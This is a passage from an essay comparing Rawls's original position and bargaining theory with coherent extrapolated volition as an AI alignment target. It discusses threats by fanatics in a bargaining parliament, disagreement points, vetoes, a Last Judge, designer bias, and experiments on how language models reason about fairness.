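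A simpler calculation than Braithwaite's shows how the threat works. Suppose an evening of playing alone is worth 10 to either man, and an evening of listening to the other is worth nothing. If they cannot agree, both play every evening, which is worth 4 an evening to Matthew and nothing to Luke. An agreement gives them 10 to share instead of 4. If they split the gain of 6 equally, Matthew gets 7 and Luke gets 3, so Matthew plays seven evenings in ten. If Matthew hated the noise as much as Luke does, they would play five each. Economists call the outcome when talks fail the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, note that a party with little to gain from agreement bargains from a stronger position.

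Rawls discusses the musicians in a footnote to section 23. He imagines that Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and that Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Braithwaite's method would then let Matthew drum whenever he liked, and Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong. Playing the drums does not entitle Matthew to more evenings. Braithwaite's answer may still be sound advice to Luke, who would do worse if he refused it. But Rawls argues that a theory of bargaining cannot tell us what is fair if it takes people's circumstances and preferences as they are. The bargaining has to begin from a morally acceptable starting point, which he designed the original position to provide.

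Behind the veil, Matthew does not know which instrument he plays or how much he minds noise, so he has nothing to threaten with. If Rawls's parties fail to agree, their disagreement point is general egoism, under which everyone does as he pleases. A strong man might do well under general egoism, but no party knows whether he is strong.

The veil of ignorance keeps threats out of the choice of principles, but they can return once it lifts. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in the 1990s that Rawls's second principle rewards them. Suppose a surgeon will work full time only for three times the usual salary. The principle allows this if the poorest patients are better off with him than without him. Cohen pointed out that the surgeon himself makes the extra pay necessary, and compared such people to a kidnapper who says, correctly, that the parents will be better off if they pay. The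 comparison is harsh, since the surgeon only withholds his own work. Under the principle, he still gets nothing extra unless the worst-off gain too.

### A parliament of delegates

In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, the AI mostly leaves matters alone when people's wishes do not cohere. Arbital later suggested that bargaining could settle some disagreements, using a method from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009) describes a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she finds it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. If she gives 90 per cent to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism, she might live selfishly but donate part of her income.

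A parliament that followed simple majorities would let the egoists ignore the utilitarians. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so every vote matters to them. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. The theory she finds most likely, at 40 per cent, favours pork pie. The others all object to pork, and one, at 10 per cent, also objects to clams. Newberry and Ord think the delegates representing these theories would probably settle on lentil curry, which few of them like best and none strongly opposes. They argue that the method encourages compromise and discourages votes for extreme options.

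For CEV, each delegate represents a living person's extrapolated wishes instead of a theory. If the delegates make no deals, each votes for their own person's favourite future, and each person has an equal chance of getting it. This is, in effect, a lottery to choose a dictator. Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" because they expect the delegates to bargain before they vote, but the delegates still compare every deal with the lottery. The lottery looks impartial because everyone has the same chance.

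### One fanatic in a hundred

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) showed that this lottery gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the heretics' delegates offer something the fanatics prefer to a small chance of it. The heretics' delegates believe the small chance is real, so they have a reason to make such an offer.

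Yudkowsky put numbers on the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. In a village of 100 people, that means one fanatic. Let 1 stand for the best future, 0 for nothing and −100 for hell, and suppose that any of the other 99 would bring about the best future for them all. For each of the 99, the lottery is worth

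0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The fanatic has only one chance in a hundred of winning the lottery, but the threatened harm is so bad that each of the other 99 people would rather have nothing than face it. They would therefore concede almost everything in return for the fanatic's promise not to harm them. Yudkowsky concludes that people like the fanatic could "steal the entire future". He specifies that they must really want the harm and not merely pretend to, so a rule against bluffing would not help.

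How much the fanatic would get depends on the bargaining, because his own prospects in the lottery are poor too. Suppose he would enjoy controlling all the world's resources exactly as much as he would enjoy the hell. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the mathematician John Nash's standard rule, under which the parties pick the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If the fanatic takes a share *x* of the resources, that product is (1.01 − *x*)⁹⁹ × (*x* − 0.01), which is largest when *x* is 0.02, or 2% of the resources. The same rule gives different results for other degrees of harm.

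| How many times as bad the harm is as the best future is good | Value of the lottery to each of the 99 | Fanatic's share of the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (he only takes the resources) | 0.99 | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 11% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | 100% |

Under Nash's rule, Yudkowsky's figures would only double the fanatic's share, but a worse threat would get him everything. Cederborg argues more generally that the more harm people want to do, the more they can ask for. He also assumes that a sufficiently clever AI could always think of something worse. One reader replied that a future AI might create minds that can be about as happy as they can be miserable. If hell were only as bad as the best future is good, the lottery would be worth 0.98 to each of the 99, and the fanatic would have hardly any bargaining power. The reader was not very confident of this, and it would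 not protect people alive now.

The fanatic may have no use for resources. Suppose the other 99 consider the worst punishment 1,000 times as bad as the best future is good, and the fanatic would accept a milder punishment. The 99 rate the milder one at −5, which is better than the lottery's −9.01. The fanatic rates the worst punishment at 100 and the milder one at 5, but the lottery at only about 1. Everybody prefers the milder punishment to the lottery and so has a reason to vote for it, although the 99 might haggle it down. But no lottery would have taken place, and the 99 would have won by 99 votes to 1 if they had voted for the future they wanted. They would accept the punishment only because their delegates believed the lottery would take place.

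Members of the same movement can also differ in this advantage. Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who say the same things in public. Todd wants animals not to suffer. Jeff finds that most people would go on eating meat even after learning about factory farms, and decides that they deserve punishment. In the parliament, Jeff would have far more influence than Todd, and perhaps more than a large number of people like Todd.

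Harsanyi's version of the veil also uses equal chances, but it works against the fanatic. His chooser has an equal chance of being any of the 100 people, so she would almost certainly be a victim in the fanatic's world, and she rejects that world more firmly the worse the harm is. In the parliament, each person instead has an equal chance of ruling, and the others will concede more to the fanatic to avoid a worse harm.

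Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build a CEV. He also thought that people of ordinary human intelligence probably should not attempt it, even with a long time to deliberate. Arbital had recommended the parliament in 2016, so a prominent proposal had contained the flaw for about seven years. Cederborg thinks nobody is likely to build this version now that the flaw is known.

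### Whatever a group wants

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (January 2025), Cederborg extends his argument about the parliament to every AI that does what a group wants, however it combines the group's wishes. He considers the perspective of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence. The AI will get its wishes about Steve from billions of people, and Steve's own view will hardly affect them. A very capable AI could get around most restrictions, so what matters most to Steve is what it wants for him. Cederborg concludes that a safe design must give each person meaningful influence over which wishes about that person the AI adopts, though he does not think this is sufficient.

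To show that no group-following AI can meet this condition, he imagines Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him. They all feel equally strongly, they agree about everything else, and nobody has any views about personal freedom. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but giving him a real say over wishes about himself would mean leaving him alone, so no AI can do both.

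The example proves that the two ideas can conflict, but only by removing the wish that would usually protect Dave. Most people have views about personal freedom, and many who dislike knuckle-cracking would be appalled if a machine rewrote someone's mind to stop it. For the same reason, Cederborg goes too far in claiming that Steve has no reason to expect help from such an AI rather than harm. He compares a group and its members to a man and his cells, since a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer may be content for all his cells to die. But a group-following AI starts from the wishes of the group's members, most of whom do not want Steve to suffer, while a man does not consult his cells to work out what he wants. This gives Steve grounds for hope, though not security. He has less reason to feel reassured because the parliament and the rescaled sums that favour people who care about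 only one outcome both looked reasonable at first.

### Another starting point

The most direct repair is to change what happens when bargaining fails. For bargaining between moral theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including a random dictator, the worst available outcome for each party, and doing nothing. They see no obvious fact that settles which is right, since theories do not really negotiate. For people, who do negotiate, one commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* pointed out that the real alternative to a deal is force. A strong party might prefer to kill the minority that disagrees with it and negotiate with whoever is left.

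| If the talks fail | Who has a threat advantage |
|---|---|
| Each person has an equal chance of ruling | People who want to harm others |
| Each person gets the worst available outcome | People who want to harm others, even more so |
| The AI does nothing | People who are already well off |
| People fight | People with armies |
| The majority decides | Any majority that holds together |

In the village of 100, if bargaining started from the worst outcomes, Nash's rule would give the fanatic everything, even if the harm were only 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Starting from doing nothing removes his threat but helps the landowner, who has 100 while the labourer has 10. If an agreement gave the landowner, the craftsman and the labourer another 90 to split equally, the landowner would have 130 and the labourer 40. For the last row, Cederborg gives the example of a bloc of 51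 per cent that mildly wishes to see the other 49 per cent suffer and would get its way without bargaining.

Each starting point favours somebody, so the designers have to make a moral decision about whose advantage is acceptable. Rawls said Braithwaite had skipped this decision. Doing nothing may well be the least bad choice, since people can at least live with it, but it treats present holdings as a fair place to begin.

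### Vetoes

A second kind of repair lets people block outcomes, perhaps by having the AI consider only options that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that among billions of people, every option, including doing nothing, will make somebody worse off, so the AI would have no options left. A fanatic distressed by unpunished heretics could block every future in which heretics go free. To prevent this, the designers would have to rule that his distress does not count.

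Another commenter suggested that people could ask the AI to remove all knowledge of them from others' minds, and that the AI should never place anyone in a world they do not consent to. Cederborg answered that the fanatics think on principle that heretics should suffer, so forgetting particular heretics would not change their wish. This answers the first suggestion better than the second. A consent rule that also covered minds the AI created would prevent the punishment, but it would do so by forbidding what the fanatics want, whatever the delegates had agreed.

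Designers could also use a Last Judge, in this case a person's extrapolated self with a veto over the result. Cederborg accepts that this might prevent a disaster. But it might fail, because the designers have to define the judge's extrapolation correctly. He also thinks a project with a dangerous goal is a bad idea whatever safeguards it has. A veto over the whole result would also let the judge make threats, unless the AI kept him from using the veto to bargain.

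### Banning hostile wishes

The parliament could instead ignore hostile wishes. Cederborg suggests that the AI count a wish about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule would protect everyone. The fanatics' votes to punish the heretics would not count, so the fanatics could no longer threaten the heretics, and the heretics would have no reason to make concessions to them.

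Some readers thought the ban unnecessary. One doubted that anybody would still want eternal torture after reflection, and suspected that people who call for it are confused. Extrapolation probably would weaken hatred in many people. But it would have to work on nearly everyone, because one exception in a thousand is enough if the harm is 1,000 times as bad as the best future is good. The same reader also proposed excluding fanatics, because he thought their wishes were objectively bad and few people would defend them. He acknowledged that people find it harder to agree on an AI when its designers decide whose morality is acceptable.

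Coherence was supposed to spare the designers from judging which desires should count. This works against a lone fanatic. If the AI subtracts opposition from support, and each of the 99 others opposes the fanatic's hell with a strength of 100, he would need a strength of more than 9,900 to prevail. Bargaining creates the problem because it was meant to give small groups with strong feelings, such as vegans, some power against an indifferent majority. A rule based only on how many people want something, and how strongly, cannot give that power to vegans and withhold it from fanatics, so the AI also has to consider what each group wants.

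Few moral rules are less controversial than a ban on wishes to torture people, and it is far easier to get right than a full list of rights, but it is hard to word. Cederborg's rule would discard a vegan's wish that Steve stop eating beef, because the wish is about Steve, he does not approve of it, and it does not express concern for him. The rule would allow her wish that the cow should live, because that wish is about the cow. A fanatic could try to get around the rule in the same way, by wishing for a purer world without mentioning heretics. A missionary could say that he wants to convert Steve by force for the good of Steve's soul. Whoever defines "about" and "well-being" will decide which of these wishes count.

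## Bias in the design of each device

Whoever describes the original position can bias its result, even though the veil of ignorance keeps the parties from favouring themselves. Suppose a landowner writes the description and tells the parties that each has an equal chance of being the landowner, the craftsman or the labourer. A party who wants the highest expected share will then let the owners keep the rent. If the labourer writes the description, he can say that nobody knows the odds and that everybody dreads the worst position, and the parties will share the rent.

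### The desired solution

Rawls writes in section 24 that he wants to define the original position "so that we get the desired solution". Part of what he desires is a fair starting point, because if the parties knew particular facts, accidents of fortune would bias the outcome. But he also means that the description can be chosen for the conception of justice it yields. In section 20 he conjectures that for every traditional conception of justice, somebody could describe an initial situation in which the parties would choose it, and he mentions descriptions that lead to total and to average utilitarianism.

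The parties' choice counts in favour of the two principles only if Rawls's description of the original position is better than its rivals. He hopes that the argument will one day become "a kind of moral geometry", in which the principles follow strictly from the description, and admits that his own reasoning falls far short of this. Even if the deduction were strict, whoever wrote the description would still influence which principles followed from it.

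Rawls also picks the options. In section 21 he gives the parties a short list of traditional conceptions to choose from, and he concedes that some principle nobody has yet formulated might be better. Suppose someone in the village thinks of a third rule about the rent, which gives the landowner 60, the craftsman 35 and the labourer 31. A cautious party would prefer this to sharing the rent, which leaves the labourer with 30, but she can't choose it if Rawls left it off the list. He calls this method unsatisfactory, and claims only that the parties would choose his principles from this list.

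### Ways of life that primary goods do not suit

The parties compare principles by the liberty, opportunity and income that people in different positions would have under each one. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Rawls's book in 1973, objected that these goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Suppose Anna wants to paint, and Josef wants to live in a village where everybody keeps the Sabbath. Liberty and income will get Anna paints and a free afternoon, but they won't get Josef pious neighbours, because his idea of a good life depends on how other people live. Nagel concluded that the original position assumes a liberal, individualistic view, on which the best we can wish for a person is to follow her own path without interference.

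Adina Schwartz made a related objection in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). Her example is a socialist who believes that good lives consist of fulfilling work and that wealth beyond a modest amount harms people. Rawls says nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want. This does not help the socialist much, because she would still live among people who wanted more, and their habits would shape her work and her children.

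In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls his original account of primary goods a serious weakness. He says it left unclear whether they are things that human psychology makes everyone want, or things that matter because of a moral ideal of the person. He chooses the second view and defines primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who can act justly and can form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life.

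Rawls concedes a good deal to Nagel in this reply. Josef may see the ability to revise his faith as a temptation rather than a need, and Rawls no longer claims that psychology shows otherwise. Rawls can still say that a party who might turn out to be either Josef or one of his less devout neighbours would not risk an enforced Sabbath. This argument is persuasive if the neighbour would lose more from enforcement than Josef would lose without it. Most liberals are sure that the neighbour would lose more, but Josef may not be.

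### Heads of families

Rawls also described the parties in the first edition as heads of families, to give them a reason to save for later generations. Okin objected in 1987 that heads of families must be men, which leaves wives unrepresented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* replies that Rawls wrote "heads" in the plural, which can include both parents, and that the parties don't know their sex anyway. The second reply is better, because a party who may be either the husband or the wife has no reason to favour husbands.

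Even so, someone who speaks for a family will tend to compare families. Suppose a household has an income of 40, and the husband spends 30 on himself and leaves 10 for his wife. A party who compares households sees only the 40, and misses that the wife lives on as little as the labourer does when the owners keep the rent. Rawls treated the parties as heads of families to protect future generations, and need not have wanted to favour husbands, but this happened to hide how families divide what they have. In the revised edition, it is only one of several ways to handle saving.

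Okin also complained that Rawls assumed the family was just and did not apply his principles inside it. Rawls answered that justice requires no particular form of family, and that wives have the same basic rights and opportunities as other citizens, which their husbands may not take away. Couples may otherwise divide their work as they choose. He also wrote that the law should entitle a wife who raises children to an equal share of what her husband earns during the marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he left unclear whether she could enforce this while they were still married.

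### What the parties believe about society

The veil lets through general facts about economics and psychology, and people with an interest in the outcome dispute many of these. Suppose an economist paid by the landowner persuades everybody that shared land goes to ruin, so that each of the three would get only 8 if they shared the rent. Even the most cautious party would then let the owners keep the rent, since the worst position under that arrangement would be worth 10.

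The philosopher Richard Miller argued in the 1970s that some general facts would undermine Rawls's result. If Marx was right about class conflict, members of a ruling class may need wealth and power so much that they could not bear to live under the two principles. A party might turn out to be one of them, and so could not honestly promise to keep the agreement. Rawls's conclusion therefore depends on Marx being wrong about this, and a Marxist would not consider that assumption neutral.

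Rawls's preference for principles that rest on simple facts is a partial safeguard. Citizens could more easily catch the landowner's economist if the principles did not depend on a forecast that only economists could follow.

The parties also assume that everyone will obey the principles they choose. The philosopher Charles Mills objected that principles for a society of perfect compliance are no use for judging a racist one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that they do apply to unjust societies, since one can measure how far a society departs from them. Rawls relies on a further theory, which must be worked out after the principles, for repairing injustice and compensating its victims. Mills's objection has more force against this part of Rawls's approach, because Rawls wrote little of that theory and people who hold wealth from past injustice benefit from any delay.

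### Testing the description

Rawls's general answer to charges of rigging the original position is that each of its conditions is open to argument. In section 4 he says that each should be natural, widely accepted and weak. The resulting principles must also fit our considered judgments in reflective equilibrium, above all those we hold most confidently, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. If a description of the original position leads to principles that allow slavery, we have a reason to change the description.

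This may seem circular, because Rawls adjusts the original position until it yields what he already believed. He would reply that firm convictions test our description of the original position, which can then guide us where we are unsure, as most people are about the fair distribution of wealth. This method is reasonable, but it makes bias hardest to detect where it is most likely. The landowner and the labourer agree that slavery is wrong, so both would reject a description that permitted it. They disagree about rent, and neither has a conviction that could expose a description biased towards the other. Rawls says in the revised preface that the case for allowing inequalities only if they help the worst off is less evident than the case for equal liberties, and is unlikely ever to be as strong.

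The test also depends on whose judgments count as considered. Rawls openly hoped that his theory would express part of the common core of the democratic tradition, and he never claimed that his principles were self-evident. But a reader from outside that tradition may not share the convictions he tests his principles against.

### What counts as extrapolation

The programmers of a CEV have to define how to get from a model of Fred's mind to a statement of what Fred would want. Yudkowsky points out that calling a procedure extrapolation does not make it one, since someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and read his volition from the waving of its leaves. He concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Baum argued in 2020 that designers cannot leave these choices to the AI, because it needs rules for whose views count, how to measure them and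 how to combine them before it can learn what people want.

In coherent extrapolated volition, the programmers choose the first direction of extrapolation, which is toward more knowledge and faster thought. The AI cannot start by asking how people would define wisdom if they were wiser, because it would need a definition of wisdom to extrapolate wiser versions of them. It can ask how they would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then use their answer to extrapolate them further.

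An objection like Nagel's applies to coherent extrapolated volition. People who write software naturally value information and quick thinking. A nun might say that people grow wise by prayer, nursing the sick and living under a religious rule, and that clever people are often further from wisdom than simple ones. If she is right, the first step of extrapolation, which imagines people knowing more and thinking faster, leads everyone away from wisdom.

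Yudkowsky can reply that he wants people extrapolated as they would wish. The AI would ask which parts of herself the nun wants her volition to include before asking what kind of AI she wants. If most people turned out not to want a machine to predict them at all, the attempt would fail harmlessly. But someone still has to decide whether the nun answers as she is now or after the AI has taught her more. If she answers after being taught, the programmers' choice has already affected her answers. Arbital acknowledges that even "know more" seems to be a value-laden term.

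Details that look technical can matter too. If people are to grow up together, the programmers must decide how the AI should simulate their conversations. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) describes experiments in which copies of a language model discussed moral dilemmas with each other. For all six models tested, groups approved of breaking moral norms for the greater good more readily after six rounds than the same model did alone. Similar shifts occur in groups of people, though mostly for different reasons. A designer who chose six rounds instead of none would therefore have chosen a more utilitarian answer, perhaps without knowing it.

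Yudkowsky accepts that such influence is unavoidable. A bird chirping outside the programmers' window might alter the future, and he began thinking about these ideas after reading Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. He objects to programmers who use their influence on purpose. He also expects their choices to concern mathematics and training methods rather than political parties or borders, which would make it hard for a programmer to tell which choice favoured her.

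### Three attempts

Yudkowsky's off switch lets the programmers steer the result if they can use it and try again often enough. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of favouring the programmers' faith, and they reject every result that does not. They have a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, chance of getting a result that does within three attempts, and a more than 99 per cent chance within sixteen.

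Yudkowsky calls it gerrymandering to search through acceptable solutions for one that especially suits you. He warns programmers to be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen solutions, which would give them 4 bits of influence, compared with 1.6 bits for three attempts. After a failure he wants them to rethink their whole strategy, and he considers anyone who needs more than three attempts incompetent.

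The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If every attempt extrapolated the same humankind reasonably well, the results would be similar, and the programmers would gain little by rejecting the first. Yudkowsky's substitutes for actual humankind could differ from it much more than those results would differ from each other.

Arbital adds a reason for restraint that does not depend on dishonesty. If a project needed a dozen attempts, its method of producing them would be badly flawed, and the one that finally passed would probably be the first with faults that nobody could see.

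### Looking at the answer

Checking what a CEV would do before it takes effect protects people from the programmers' errors but exposes them to the programmers' prejudices. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at the future it would bring about, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They will want to override it, which would defeat the purpose of building one. If they refuse to look, they may miss a mistake in their program, and the machine may turn their world into paperclips.

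Yudkowsky's compromise is the Last Judge, whom the programmers choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge looks at the predicted outcome and may answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky is not certain that a project would need one. As a general rule, he thinks people should not trust any part of the system until they have seen that it works better than they do, and he applies this to the AI's ability to check its own design.

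Arbital proposes a way to ensure that the judge reveals only the verdict. The judge could sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The programmers would then never learn what the judge disliked, so they could not use it to shape their next attempt. But the explosives would give the judge a strong reason to say yes. A project could look for a volunteer who did not mind dying, though such a person might be a poor judge of whether a future is worth living in.

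Yudkowsky thinks something about the future is guaranteed to horrify us, however good it is. He asks the reader to imagine being the judge and seeing infants whom the AI has allowed to develop into strange minds of their own, while their bereaved parents weep and philosophers offer wise justifications. He doesn't expect this to happen, but says a judge might face this sort of dilemma. A judge from 1800 who saw today's interracial marriages might well have refused approval.

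Almost anyone could serve as judge if the only danger were an obviously bad future, such as one filled with paperclips. Where decent people disagree, the verdict depends on who the judge is, so the programmers can influence the outcome by choosing the judge. Although this lets them block futures but not design one, they also decide what counts as broad-minded.

### Limits that no wish may override

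Designers could instead rule out some results in advance. In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan propose that an AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. People's preferences would settle its tone, its conventions and a wide range of legitimate trade-offs between values, but could not override these requirements. Kazeev and Phan want to test each requirement against something other than people's approval, such as forecasting scores for accuracy.

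Such tests leave less room for bias, because a forecast is right or wrong regardless of whom it helps. Lawfulness is more open to bias. Kazeev and Phan use the term to mean that rules apply predictably and impersonally, and they do not claim that every law is just. They recognise that some laws, such as the European "right to be forgotten", require an AI to omit information, and they would have the AI disclose this where the law allows. They say that if a government orders an AI to assert something false, the developer must obey or leave the market. A government could therefore bias the limits without having helped to write them.

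Kazeev and Phan also relax the demand for honesty a little. They let an AI draft a persuasive sales pitch, because people would abandon an assistant that lectured them, but they don't let it invent a customer's testimonial. Somebody has to choose a compromise on how strictly to enforce this limit. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights because he feared getting it wrong, and the same worry applies to a shorter list.

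### Who can rerun the reasoning

Rawls requires that reasoning from the original position give the same result no matter who does it or when, which gives readers a test for bias. If a landowner and a labourer both work through the argument and reach different principles, either one of them has relied on something the veil should hide or the description of the original position is incomplete. They can go through the steps together to find where they disagree.

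Real people bring their own biases to the exercise. W. Russell Neuman, in *Justice After Identity*, observes that a wealthy person who imagines being behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. He also reports that Rawls's critics worry that someone who sets race aside may also set aside what people know about racism. Readers with different biases can correct one another, but they will not notice a bias they all share.

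Neuman suggests that a language model might do better. It has no class, sex or childhood, but it has learned from the writing of people of many kinds, so it might approach impartiality by accumulating identities rather than taking them away, as Rawls does. Neuman does not assume that this works, because educated and English-speaking people wrote a disproportionate share of the text, and companies then train their models to sound fair. A model that recommends redistribution might be reasoning as Rawls's parties do or repeating phrases that its trainers rewarded. Neuman proposes to tell the difference by varying what the model believes about itself.

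| What researchers tell the model | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who it is | Its ordinary judgment |
| That it is rich or poor, an employer or a worker | Whether a social position changes that judgment |
| That it does not know which position it will occupy | Whether the veil makes a difference |
| That it has an equal chance of being each person | Whether it then favours average welfare, like Harsanyi's chooser |

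He would also invent societies of Orins, Belans and Taves so that the model could not rely on familiar opinions about real groups. In another test, the group that used to dominate a society is now the worst off. A model that reasons like Rawls's parties should protect whichever group is worst off now, regardless of its history.

The way researchers set up such a test can decide the result. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes experiments in which language models allocated resources among recipients. When the researchers limited the models to short answers, the allocations became less fair and more efficient. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it had to answer in a single sentence. Someone who favored efficiency could have pushed the results that way by asking for short answers, without mentioning efficiency.

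### Checking a CEV from outside

Readers can repeat an experiment on a language model, but following the reasoning of a CEV would be much harder. Yudkowsky explains that the AI might pick something good enough across the range of its predictions about humankind, which might not match any individual's best decision. A critic may therefore have no single line of argument to examine. Yudkowsky also does not want the machine to show its reasoning, so a citizen who suspected the programmers of tilting the result would get no explanation from it.

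Before anyone ran the extrapolation, outsiders could still read its definition and look for suspicious exceptions, much as Rawls's readers look for names and rigged descriptions. Teams from rival countries might also write their own versions and compare the results. If the results agreed, a bias private to one team would be an unlikely explanation, though the teams might share a bias.

Neuman objects to governments asking a model what a community would say instead of asking the community, which he calls "technocratic ventriloquism". He wants the people affected to be able to correct what the model says about them. CEV makes some provision for this. Yudkowsky expects that as people learn and mature, their actual decisions will come to match their volitions, until they can govern themselves by direct vote. Until then, the AI decides how far to trust their votes, using a definition of volition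 that began with the programmers.
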